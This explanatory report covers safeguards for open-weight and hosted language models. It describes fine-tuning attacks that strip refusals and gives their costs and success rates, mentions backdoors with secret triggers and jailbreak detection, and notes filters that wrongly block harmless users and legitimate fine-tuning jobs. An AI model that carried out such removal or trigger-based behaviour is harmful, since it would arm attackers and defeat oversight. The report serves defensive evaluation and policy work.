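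The same pretraining can also serve a company's closed products. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could give everyone the same filtered model and give trusted customers access to a separate library of sensitive texts. A filtered model can still use dangerous documents it is given, which attackers can exploit, but here the provider would control the documents.

Developers could also share the cost of filtering. Bengio and colleagues list shared filters for weapons-related text among their research priorities, and O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code, though not the text they removed. A good shared filter would save each developer from having to hire its own biologists, much as SafeHtml saved Google's product teams from having to become security experts.

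Biological weapons are a weakest-link risk, and Özcan and colleagues note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. Older unfiltered models also stay available. Filtering helps only once all the most capable open models are filtered and the old ones are too far behind to be useful, so the first company to pay for a filter adds little protection on its own.

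### Goals and honesty

Filtering is much less promising for controlling how a model behaves than for limiting what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two earlier projects in which researchers filtered toxic and other harmful text out of pretraining data. After safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to trick than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on models from one of the projects and found that filtering gave no consistent protection against fine-tuning.

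They suspect the difference lies in how much precise information a behaviour needs. Only a small share of documents contain the facts needed to make a biological weapon, and a model that hasn't seen them can't easily work them out. Insulting someone or agreeing to a harmful request takes no rare facts. Lying probably doesn't either, because a model could learn how deception works from novels, court reports and children's stories, and no developer could remove all of those.

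The same experiments are evidence that pretraining data affects behaviour, but not in the direction that developers who filter it expect. The researchers proposed that a model may need to understand harmful behaviour before it can learn to avoid it, so developers might do better to leave some bad examples in and explain what is wrong with them. This is a guess about toxicity and refusals, and honesty or long-term goals could work differently. For those, developers still have to rely mainly on post-training, whose effects are the easiest for further training to undo.

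## Testing what survives deliberate removal

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it further, so a developer who tests only the published version learns little about the version a criminal might use. Yet of the ten popular models whose documentation Casper and colleagues checked, only gpt-oss came with tests of a tampered version. By running such tests before release, a developer can learn how dangerous the model would be without its safeguards and can still decide to keep the weights private.

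### How to test before release

The tester should assume that the attacker has every parameter and can change any of them. Many developers instead report how often the published model refuses harmful requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls this a key flaw, because determined attackers will fine-tune the model first.

The tester should also try each kind of alteration with many settings. One attempt with a badly chosen learning rate might leave the refusals mostly intact, but an attacker would try again with a different one.

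The altered model has to stay useful, or the result means little. When Hossain and colleagues looked for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B without any such condition, they got one that agreed to harmful requests but whose score on a test of knowledge and reasoning had fallen from 59% to 18%. A model in that state probably can't help anyone do much. The tester is therefore looking for

worst case = max H(M′), over altered models M′ with U(M′) ≥ 0.9 × U(M),

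where M is the original model, H measures harmfulness and U measures usefulness. The 0.9 lets the altered model lose up to a tenth of its ability. Nobody can try every alteration, so the number a tester reports is a minimum, and a real attacker might find something worse.

Finally, some testers should come from outside the team that designed the defence. Researchers who invent a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, far more than outside teams find. This can happen without dishonesty, because inventors usually test against the attacks they had in mind when they designed the defence.

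### What TamperBench found

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to apply the same tests to every model. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering.

They altered each model in nine ways. Two imitate accidental erosion by fine-tuning on harmless data, six fine-tune on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal state while it runs. They tried 40 combinations of settings for each model and alteration, or about 7,500 trials in all. They scored harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. They measured usefulness with 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam, and rejected any altered model that had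 lost more than 10% of its original score.

Worst-case harmfulness was above 0.74 for all 21 models, and between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. An attacker wouldn't need to find the best method, since all six kinds of harmful fine-tuning produced average harmfulness between 0.76 and 0.84. One kind did the most damage in 14 models, so a tester who tried only that kind would have missed the worst case in the other seven.

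Larger models did no better. In a smaller set of trials, one kind of harmful fine-tuning brought Llama 3 70B to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8B version, and Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81.

Tamper-resistant training helped very little. The table compares the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct with two of its specially trained versions.

| Version | Worst-case harmfulness | MMLU-Pro score before any alteration |
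|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.88 | about 45% |
| CRL | 0.87 | about 45% |
| TAR | 0.76 | about 18% |

The last column shows that TAR, the method that trains against simulated attacks, had removed most of the model's ability before anyone attacked it. Some of this drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. TAR otherwise looks like the best of these methods.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven published defences to three models. Four of the defences left average harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended figure on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others cut the Llama models' exam scores from around 40% to below 10%, and harmful fine-tuning still raised those models' harmfulness to 0.70 or more.

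The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data containing 2% harmful examples. After some tuning, a defence called Booster cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07, though on one Llama model the drop was only from 0.56 to 0.41. This doesn't help against a criminal, who has no reason to keep the attack this weak. But it could help Fernley, whose data would be 2% harmful if 120 of its 6,000 old conversations contained something vile that nobody had noticed.

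TamperBench measures whether refusals survive tampering, and its results on that are about as clear as any in this field. It doesn't measure whether the altered model has any dangerous knowledge. A model with 8 billion parameters can give an answer about nerve gas that is specific and convincing but wrong. The experiments also left out models trained on filtered data, which leaves less to extract once the refusals are gone.

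### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

A developer has to remove a model's safeguards and test its skills to find out how dangerous it is without them. Wallace and colleagues did this at OpenAI before the company released gpt-oss in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, applying OpenAI's best training methods to the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

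OpenAI researchers made one version of gpt-oss that refused almost nothing and scored about as well as the original on general tests. They then trained further versions to be as capable as possible in biology or hacking. They left out a third danger OpenAI tracks, a model's ability to improve itself, because gpt-oss was nowhere near the level of concern.

The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged that o3 fell short of "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help with creating known threats.

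The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3 on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and beat it by one point on the other. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with OpenAI, and the results were slightly less reassuring. On average, the altered model did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing.

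Training for hacking made almost no difference. The altered model solved slightly more professional-level puzzles, but the gain was within the margin of error and o3 still did better. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on a promising approach too early, which had little to do with hacking. These results were reassuring about gpt-oss, but they also meant that a later model with better general skills could be much more dangerous without any special training.

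The study also helps explain why filtering seemed to do so little for gpt-oss. Besides removing some hazardous text, OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss had similar biology scores to o4-mini, which was trained without that cut. Halving the data on a subject is a much weaker measure than leaving it all out, so this result is poor evidence against thorough filtering.

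These results contributed in two ways to OpenAI's decision to publish the model's parameters, according to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). An internal safety committee reviewed them and concluded that even the altered model didn't reach High capability in either domain. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

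The second finding is less certain than the first, because Wallace and colleagues didn't fine-tune the rival models, whose worst-case risk may be higher than they measured. If so, the comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was. Their estimate for gpt-oss could also be too low, since they used fairly small datasets and simple tools. They warn that small increases in risk can build up over many releases, and the standard Thinking Machines later used for Inkling has the same weakness.

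Most developers can't spend millions on attacking their own model, but they could still ask first what the model can do without its safeguards, and then how it compares with what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High capability if progress continued. A test like theirs would then show that the developer should keep the parameters private, but not how to release them safely.

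### How far removal has spread

As early as 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported undoing the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat, including the 70-billion-parameter version, for less than $200. In 2024, Volkov removed Llama 3's safety training on a single chip, in one minute for the 8B model and half an hour for the 70B.

Those models couldn't do much harm, but GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, is more worrying. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis from Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that it can build complete cyberattacks on its own. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

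*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives more of Anthropic's figures. GLM-5.3 built a working attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release. Permanently removing GLM-5.3's refusals cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing time, and it estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The original model refused more than 90% of clearly harmful requests, while the modified model refused between 2% and 12% and answered science questions as well as before.

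Removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost more than removing them from Llama 2, as expected for a model with 320 billion parameters. A criminal gang that wanted a tool of this quality could still easily afford the removal.

Vonk points out that Anthropic's report deserves some suspicion, because Anthropic sells closed models and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, though it placed the model about four months behind the best American ones. Anthropic's description of the model as released "without meaningful safeguards" is harder to accept as it stands, because Z.ai had trained it to refuse, and those refusals worked until someone set out to defeat them.

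Other people put modified versions of GLM-5.3 online within days of its release. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026, before GLM-5.3 came out, Hugging Face was already hosting more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. That is about 0.2% of the models on the site. The count relies on publishers' own tags, so it misses untagged models whose safeguards were removed, and it counts a weak old model the same as a powerful new one.

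*AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026) describes a subscription that lets customers use open-weight models without downloading anything, after the seller has permanently removed the models' safeguards.

Some models have few safeguards for an attacker to remove. The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

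### Whether removable safeguards are worth building

A safeguard that anyone can strip out for $1,200 can still prevent harm by careless users, because they don't strip it out. Nobody at Fernley is going to pay to make its assistant more willing to give tenants bad advice about gas. The danger for Fernley is that Qwen's refusals will erode by accident, and a stranger's ability to delete them on purpose makes no difference to its tenants.

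Removable safeguards may also deter some people who do mean harm. A teenager who asks a model for help with an attack and gets a refusal may not care enough to find another model. Someone who wants GLM-5.3 with its safeguards removed also has to run it, which takes data-centre hardware. Each extra step probably deters a few people, although none of the studies here measured how many.

But only one person has to do the work. Suppose 500 people want a copy of a model without its safeguards, and removing them costs $1,200. Doing this separately would cost the group $600,000, and most of them would lack the skill. If one person does it and uploads the result, the total cost is $1,200, or $2.40 each. In Hirshleifer's terms, removal is a best-shot good for attackers, because a single success supplies everybody.

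Because attackers can share their results, a tamper-resistance defence has to stop the most capable person who is willing to publish. Raising the cost of an attack to $12,000 would stop many attackers if they couldn't share, but it won't stop that person. None of the defences in TamperBench came close to meeting this standard.

Even with a shared copy, the other 499 people have to find it, trust whoever uploaded it, and have somewhere to run it. Trusting the uploader is risky because a file offered to aspiring criminals is a good place to hide malicious code. But a subscription at $20 a month solves most of these problems.

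Refusal training is worth having in any model that ordinary companies will build on, because it prevents accidents even though attackers can remove it. But when developers assess whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, they should give refusal training almost no weight and assume the refusals have already been removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Filtering the training data deserves more weight, because its effects survive fine-tuning much better than refusals do.

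### Hub rules, staged release and withheld weights

If sharing makes removal so effective, a hub could refuse to host stripped models. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or generate malicious code. In early October 2026, the company took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its publisher had advertised for offensive hacking. In November, Stokel-Walker found other models with similar descriptions still on the site, including more from the same publisher. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only one.

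The rule depends on what a model was designed for, which is hard to judge from a file. Security teams use stripped models to test their own defences, and some people use them because they dislike being refused. The developer of a popular removal tool told Stokel-Walker that it "turns a model into an answering machine" and nothing more. Andy Arditi, whose 2024 research laid the scientific basis for one common way of stripping models, said he felt "a bit torn" about whether hubs should host them.

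A stricter rule would also push some stripped models onto other sites, though it could still be worthwhile. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals can remove safeguards themselves, but sees a difference between that and distributing the results on a mass scale. Hugging Face could start by removing stripped copies of the few models that are very good at hacking, where the case for removal is strongest, and leave thousands of weaker ones alone.

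A developer can also delay releasing the parameters. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but withheld its parameters for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Selected security partners got access first. This improved on the practice Casper and colleagues had found in 2025.

The delay gives defenders time to find flaws in their own software, but it can't make the safeguards last. Critics quoted by Baptista and Chen made this point when the model came out, and people had removed its safeguards within days of getting the parameters. Two weeks is also very short, because many organisations need longer than that just to install a fix. There may be many flaws to fix: Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000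 vulnerabilities in critical software.

Withholding the parameters altogether, as Anthropic does, is the most effective of these measures for a single model. The company can screen requests and close accounts, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded file. But withholding one model's parameters does little about a risk that depends on the least careful developer. Lambert (2026) recounts in *GLM-5.2 is the step change for open agents* that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, days after US export restrictions had effectively banned Claude Fable 5.

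Withholding also gives a few companies control over a technology that everyone else depends on. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts NVIDIA's Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who favours caution. Both companies have money at stake. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, says preventing concentrated power is the clearest argument for open models. Fernley has a similar interest on a smaller scale, because a supplier can raise the price of a hosted model or change it without asking, but can't do either to a file on Fernley's own machine.

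### Hardening society instead

Some people think the argument over parameters is misdirected, because the capability will spread anyway and the useful work is in making attacks fail. Wallace and colleagues also call for more investment in technologies that help society withstand biological and cyber threats, but they want it in addition to better safeguards.

Nathan Lambert, a co-author of *The ATOM Report*, argued in early October 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level of hacking ability and its parameters had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected more security incidents than before, but not a sudden collapse.

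Lambert reasons partly that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from any Firefox user who visited it. A criminal would still have to get people to visit the page before Firefox's developers fixed the flaw. Defenders can use the same model to find the flaw first, and Lambert thinks open models help keep attackers and defenders in balance.

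Lambert returned to the subject at the end of the month, after a rush of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" may be the wrong word for a period in which the software industry has to change how it works at great expense. The disclosures don't settle whether he was right, because defenders often find the flaws that are disclosed, and he doesn't trace the recent attacks to open-weight models in particular.

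A bigger problem with using GLM-5.3 to judge what would have happened in April is that defenders had been working with Mythos Preview for nearly five months when GLM-5.3's parameters came out. If the weeks after the release were calm, that may be because defenders had already fixed many of the flaws a stripped GLM-5.3 would have found. The calm would then be evidence that withholding a model for a while works if defenders use the time.

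Hardening also works better against some dangers than others. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of machines, but a new vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and manufacture, and people have to agree to take it. A developer whose stripped model proved good at biology could not expect society to adapt within a few months, so it would have much stronger reasons to keep the parameters private.

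## Setting defaults on cloud platforms and in deployment software

A company that sells access to a model without releasing its parameters can put filters around it that customers can't remove. It has to decide how strict those filters should be for thousands of businesses it knows little about. Microsoft filters harmful content by default, while Amazon and Google leave most of that filtering to the customer.

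### A request on Azure

Suppose Fernley stops using its own model and moves the assistant to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which sells access to OpenAI's models. A tenant types, "The boiler smells of gas. Can I relight it?"

Azure runs a user's message through several classifiers before the model receives it. Four of them rate the message safe, low, medium or high for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Another looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules. If the message passes, the model writes an answer, and Azure checks it for the same four harms, for song lyrics and other protected text, and for code copied from public sources.

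By default, Microsoft blocks anything rated medium or high. When it blocks something, Fernley's program gets an error naming the category, and the engineer has to decide what to show the tenant instead of an answer.

Stricter settings aren't always safer. Microsoft's example of low-severity self-harm content is a message from someone who has thoughts of hurting themselves after a friend's suicide and asks for advice. The default setting allows this message, but the strictest setting would block it, so someone in distress would get an error message.

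The tenant's question about gas rightly passes the filters. A dangerously wrong answer would probably pass too, because bad advice about boilers isn't one of the four harms they check for. Azure has a filter that compares answers with documents the customer supplies, such as a gas safety manual. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, this filter and another for personal information in answers are still in preview and off by default. A third filter, for malicious instructions hidden in documents the model reads, is out of preview but also off by default. Fernley's new defaults would therefore protect it much better against abusive content than against dangerous advice about gas, the failure most likely to hurt a tenant.

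### What customers can change

Every Azure customer can change the threshold for each of the four harms, separately for requests and answers. Fernley, for instance, could block violent content only when it is high-severity. It could also switch off the jailbreak and protected-material checks without approval.

Fernley would need Microsoft's approval to turn off a harm filter, or to have the classifiers label content without blocking it. Microsoft accepts applications only from customers that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme. *Configure content filters* says that new customers can't currently become managed ones, so a four-person company like Fernley has little chance of qualifying. Fernley therefore effectively has to filter at least as much as the loosest setting available to everyone.

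This resembles Google's requirement that programmers ask security experts before using a risky function, but it has some weak points. A developer can override the deployment's filter configuration by naming a different one in a single request, which a colleague could easily miss. Microsoft also confusingly describes the low threshold as the "least restrictive" in its overview of guardrails, although that setting flags the most content. A customer who trusted the label could choose the opposite of the setting they wanted.

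Microsoft has made its default setting for jailbreak detection stricter. An older version of its instructions, *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service*, lists detection as off by default, while a later version, *How to configure content filters with Azure AI Foundry*, lists it as on.

### Watching for patterns of abuse

Filters check one exchange at a time, and a person looking for a gap may try hundreds of wordings. Microsoft therefore also monitors each customer's traffic for repeated signs of abuse. When its system finds them, it may select a sample of requests and answers, which an AI model reviews by default without storing the text. Authorised employees read flagged material when necessary. If Microsoft confirms the abuse, it can slow down or suspend the account.

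A law firm may not want Microsoft's employees to read its clients' messages. Eligible customers can apply to turn off human review and the data storage it requires, although automated review may continue. Microsoft warns that it may detect abuse less accurately without human reviewers. If automated review finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft may ask the customer to accept human review again.

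OpenAI has a similar system for customers who buy from it directly. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk and warns an organisation if its requests repeatedly reach a high risk level. If these requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. It currently restricts individual users for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

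This could be harsh on Fernley, which might lose its assistant because one tenant kept asking about nerve gas. Developers can avoid that by sending OpenAI an anonymous code for each user, which lets OpenAI block the tenant without cutting off everyone else. OpenAI recommends the codes but doesn't require them, and it currently can't unblock a code. Software kits that connect products to OpenAI could send a code for each user by default, which would protect developers who never read about the option.

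### Amazon and Google

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells models from many companies through a service called Bedrock. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes a wider choice of filters than Azure's defaults. A customer can ban whole topics, hide personal details, or check answers against source documents or logical rules. Fernley could use these to stop its assistant from giving any instructions about gas appliances, but it would first have to create a guardrail and then name it in its requests. Small companies will probably do this about as rarely as Sails users turned on their optional defence.

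Amazon lets larger customers set their own default. Since April 2026, a company's security team has been able to apply one guardrail to every account in the organisation, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*. A department can add stricter filters, which Bedrock enforces together with the company's guardrail. AWS warns that a wrong guardrail identifier leaves the safeguards unenforced, but it also makes the models unusable, so the mistake is hard to overlook. AWS advertises that its guardrails block "up to 88%" of harmful content, but a buyer can't learn much from this figure without also knowing how many harmless requests they block.

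Some monitoring on Bedrock doesn't depend on guardrails. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, in the edition for Amazon's European cloud, says that automated systems look for images of child sexual abuse and may report them to the authorities. Amazon keeps all traffic to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, with a temporary exception for some large customers, and its staff may review what a classifier flags. For most OpenAI models it keeps only flagged traffic, and for the open-weight gpt-oss models it doesn't keep even that. Anyone can run gpt-oss elsewhere without supervision, so monitoring it on Bedrock would achieve less.

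Google has moved its default in the opposite direction from Microsoft. An older Google page shows that the Gemini filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content used to block anything with a medium or high probability of being unsafe. They are now off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Google's *Safety settings* attributes this to "the model's inherent safety". In other words, Google relies on Gemini's own training to refuse harmful requests.

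That is more reasonable for Gemini than for Qwen, whose refusals anyone can strip out. But it removes a second check that might catch what the model's training misses. Google gives no figures for how much additional harmful content gets through.

The table shows what a new customer gets.

| Platform | On by default | Off until the customer acts | Who can turn off the main harm filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
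| Azure OpenAI | Four harm filters, jailbreak and protected-material checks, abuse monitoring | Checks for hidden instructions, personal data and unsupported answers | Approved customers |
| Amazon Bedrock | Automated abuse detection, including for child abuse images | All Guardrails filters | Any customer, unless its own organisation enforces them |
| Google Gemini | Child-safety protections; on Google Cloud, also a filter for personal data | Filters for harassment, hate, sexual and dangerous content | Any customer |

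Customers should test these settings instead of relying on the documentation. Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* says the filters are off by default, but instructions further down the same page still give the older, stricter default. Protection can also depend on whose model the customer picks. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a child-abuse check that covers only images in requests, not the model's output.

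Google could fix a filter for every customer at once, but it doesn't update the adjustable filters for models it has already released, so any improvement comes with a later model.

### Screening fine-tuning jobs

Cloud companies that let customers fine-tune their models also have to deal with eroded refusals. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes two compulsory checks for models of the GPT-4o generation. Azure first scans the training data for the four harms and stops the job if it finds too much harmful content. After training, it simulates conversations with the new model and blocks deployment if the rate of harmful answers exceeds a fixed limit. Customers can't change the limit for either check, and they don't pay for a training run that fails.

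The second check matters more for Fernley because its old conversations about repairs would probably pass the scan but could still weaken the model's refusals. The simulated conversations might reveal this. Azure runs the test automatically, whereas TRL users have to add one themselves.

Neither check is enough against a determined attacker. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) warns that an attacker can use completely innocuous-looking training data to produce a model that behaves well until it receives a secret trigger. Azure's simulated conversations are unlikely to include that trigger.

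The checks also stop legitimate work. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, described a company that already had permission to modify Azure's content filters. Its fine-tuning job still failed because the check flagged 70 examples as violent. The company said it needed those examples for a classifier it was building.

Customers of OpenAI have described similar problems. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a user reports that OpenAI rejected a harmless training file even though its own moderation tool had flagged nothing. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, another user reports repeating an earlier training run with the same data and settings, but the new model failed a safety check that the earlier one had passed. A reply said that OpenAI had issued an update to prevent this from happening again. These are single complaints, and outsiders can't check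 the data. Providers could still make such failures easier to understand by numbering each version of the check and announcing changes.

### Renting only the processors

Fernley originally planned to rent a machine and run Qwen on it with vLLM. Tenants' messages would then go straight to Fernley's software, bypassing the cloud company's filters.

Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a workshop with GitHub, distinguishes between companies that run a model for their users and people who run one themselves. A company that runs the model can monitor its use much as the maker of an app can, but use of a model on someone's own computer may go entirely unmonitored.

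A rented machine falls between the two. The cloud company knows who is paying, which chips they rent and for how long, and how much data goes in and out. It might notice a huge training run or a stolen credit card. It would have to look inside Fernley's machine to find out whether Fernley's assistant gives bad advice, and few business customers would accept that. It can close the account after a complaint, but it can apply filters like Azure's only if the customer chooses to send messages through them.

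Microsoft says it hasn't evaluated the open models from Hugging Face that it also offers on Azure, so a familiar brand doesn't guarantee that anyone has checked a model.

### How a guard model works

If Fernley keeps its own machine, it can add a filter by running a guard model alongside Qwen. The best-known family is Meta's Llama Guard. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes Llama Guard 3 as a version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that Meta fine-tuned to classify content. Fernley's software would give it a list of prohibited categories and the tenant's message. Llama Guard would reply with "safe", or with "unsafe" and the category. The software would then block the message or pass it to Qwen, and check Qwen's answer the same way.

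A guard model has to be accurate, but it also has to be quick because the user is waiting. Researchers usually measure accuracy with the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR ÷ (P + R),

where P is the share of flagged items that really are harmful and R is the share of harmful items that the guard flags. A perfect guard scores 100%. *RealGuard* (2026) compared several guards on harmful requests.

| Guard model | F1 score on requests | Delay per check |
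|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 68.8% | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.5% | 62 ms |
| GuardReasoner (8B) | 81.0% | 792 ms |
| RealGuard (8B) | 82.8% | 57 ms |

Llama Guard is quick because its reply is only about three tokens long. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning first, which improves accuracy but takes most of a second. RealGuard reasons without writing the steps down. RealGuard's developers ran this comparison, so the accuracy figures may be somewhat biased in its favor, but the speed gap between RealGuard and GuardReasoner is too large for that to matter much. The newer Llama Guard was slower and less accurate than the old one, so a developer can't assume that the latest version is an improvement.

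*GLiGuard* (2026) presents a much smaller guard, with 0.3 billion parameters, that came within 1.4 points of the best model's F1 score. It took as little as 26 ms, and its slowest case took 73 ms, compared with 486 ms for an 8-billion-parameter guard from Qwen. Fernley could probably run a guard this small on the machine it already rents.

With OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, the developer instead writes a policy in ordinary language, and the model applies it to each message. Fernley could write, "Flag any answer that tells a tenant to relight a gas appliance," which would cover the danger that Azure's default categories miss.

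*CourtGuard* (2026) reports that the smaller, 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard caught 311 of 345 harmful items (90%) and wrongly flagged 35 of 505 harmless ones (7%). Its extra training helped, since an ordinary gpt-oss model of the same size caught 68% and wrongly flagged 23% when used as a judge.

But gpt-oss-safeguard doesn't come with a default policy, so *AprielGuard* had to write one before testing it. Fernley would have to do the same, and a company that hasn't thought about gas leaks won't write a rule about them. The model would be more useful to small companies if it came with a few good starting policies.

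### Turning written policies into tests

ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), a non-profit launched in February 2025 to build free safety software for online platforms, could help with this. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard. A small company that can't hire its own trust and safety team could reuse tools and policies that larger platforms have already tried.

Red Hat is working on a related problem with asago, an open-source project it announced in 2026 with ten partners, including IBM Research, Microsoft, NVIDIA and the Alan Turing Institute. Many companies have written rules for what their AI may do, but someone has to turn them into tests. If people do this by hand for every new agent, approval is slow and auditors struggle to see what was checked.

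The plan for asago has four steps:

1. A program reads the policy and matches it to risks in IBM's Risk Atlas, a catalogue of things that can go wrong with AI.
2. A second program considers what the particular agent does and writes test scenarios for the relevant risks.
3. Existing testing tools run those scenarios against the agent.
4. A recommender suggests fixes for the failures, starting with guardrails, and the team tests again.

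Suppose Fernley's policy says that the assistant must never give instructions about gas appliances. asago might generate a conversation in which a tenant says their baby is cold and begs for help relighting the boiler. If the assistant gives instructions, the recommender could suggest a rule for the output filter, and the same conversation would test whether the rule works.

Most of this doesn't exist yet. Developers can already try the policy-matching step and midojo, a separate tool for testing whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. No results show that asago makes deployed agents safer. Asago also needs a written policy to start from, so it will help a bank before it helps Fernley. Still, the design suits the way companies work, because a manager who can't program can write a rule and later see whether the assistant follows it.

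### Servers and agents

vLLM and llama.cpp, another popular program for running open models, have generally left content filtering to the developer.

A maintainer could ship a small guard model switched on, with a visible setting to turn it off. The main difficulty is that the same server program may run a children's tutor, a crime novelist's assistant or a model that never talks to people, and one policy can't suit them all. Server programs also compete on speed, and a guard would slow them down. A more realistic default might be to ask the developer to choose a policy when a server first goes online, with "none" as an option.

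Agents need protection against harmful actions as well as harmful text. Fernley's assistant, for example, might book 50 plumbers without writing anything offensive. Microsoft's agent service, whose guardrails are still in preview, can check the user's message, the agent's request to a tool, the tool's reply and the final answer, but it checks the two tool steps only if the guardrail includes them. A guardrail on the agent replaces the model's, which applies only if the agent has none. A strict guardrail on the model therefore gives no protection if someone attaches a loose one to the agent.

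Permissions and sandboxes limit the damage more directly. Permissions determine which actions need a person's approval, and sandboxes keep a program from reaching the rest of the computer. Frameworks have different defaults. In early 2024, Microsoft's AutoGen began using a sandbox to run model-written code unless the developer opted out. LangChain developers have to add an approval step if they want a person to approve a tool's actions. Claude Code now relies mainly on an automated check.

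For Fernley, a sensible default would let the assistant look up plumbers freely and book one visit below a set price, but require it to ask a person about anything else. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a guard that checks an agent's actions against policies that developers can edit. A full review takes about 240 ms, a negligible delay when booking a plumber. The guard judged 94% of 7,033 test records correctly, but its accuracy depended heavily on the task. On one test of insecure code, it scored 97% when given single functions and 50% when given them in pairs. A hard spending limit is cruder, but it makes no classification errors.

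### Why most blocked requests are harmless

Imagine a platform that handles one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. It blocks

0.95 × 1,000 = 950 harmful requests and

0.01 × 999,000 = 9,990 harmless ones.

Fewer than 9% of the blocked requests are harmful, and customers see more than ten false alarms for every real one. In general, if a share p of requests is harmful, and the filter catches a share r of those and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, the share of blocks that are correct is

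rp ÷ (rp + f(1 − p)).

When harmful requests are rare (small p), the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on how often the filter flags harmless requests (f). For half the blocks to be correct in this example, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 1,000, rather than one in 100.

Published accuracy scores don't show this, because harmful items make up a far larger share of test sets than of real traffic. About 41% of the items in the *CourtGuard* test were harmful. If gpt-oss-safeguard had the same error rates on the imaginary platform, it would block about 900 harmful requests and 69,000 harmless ones. It would probably do much better in practice, since test sets tend to include many borderline cases and most real requests are obviously fine. Even so, a developer can't tell from a score of 92% how many customers will have harmless requests blocked.

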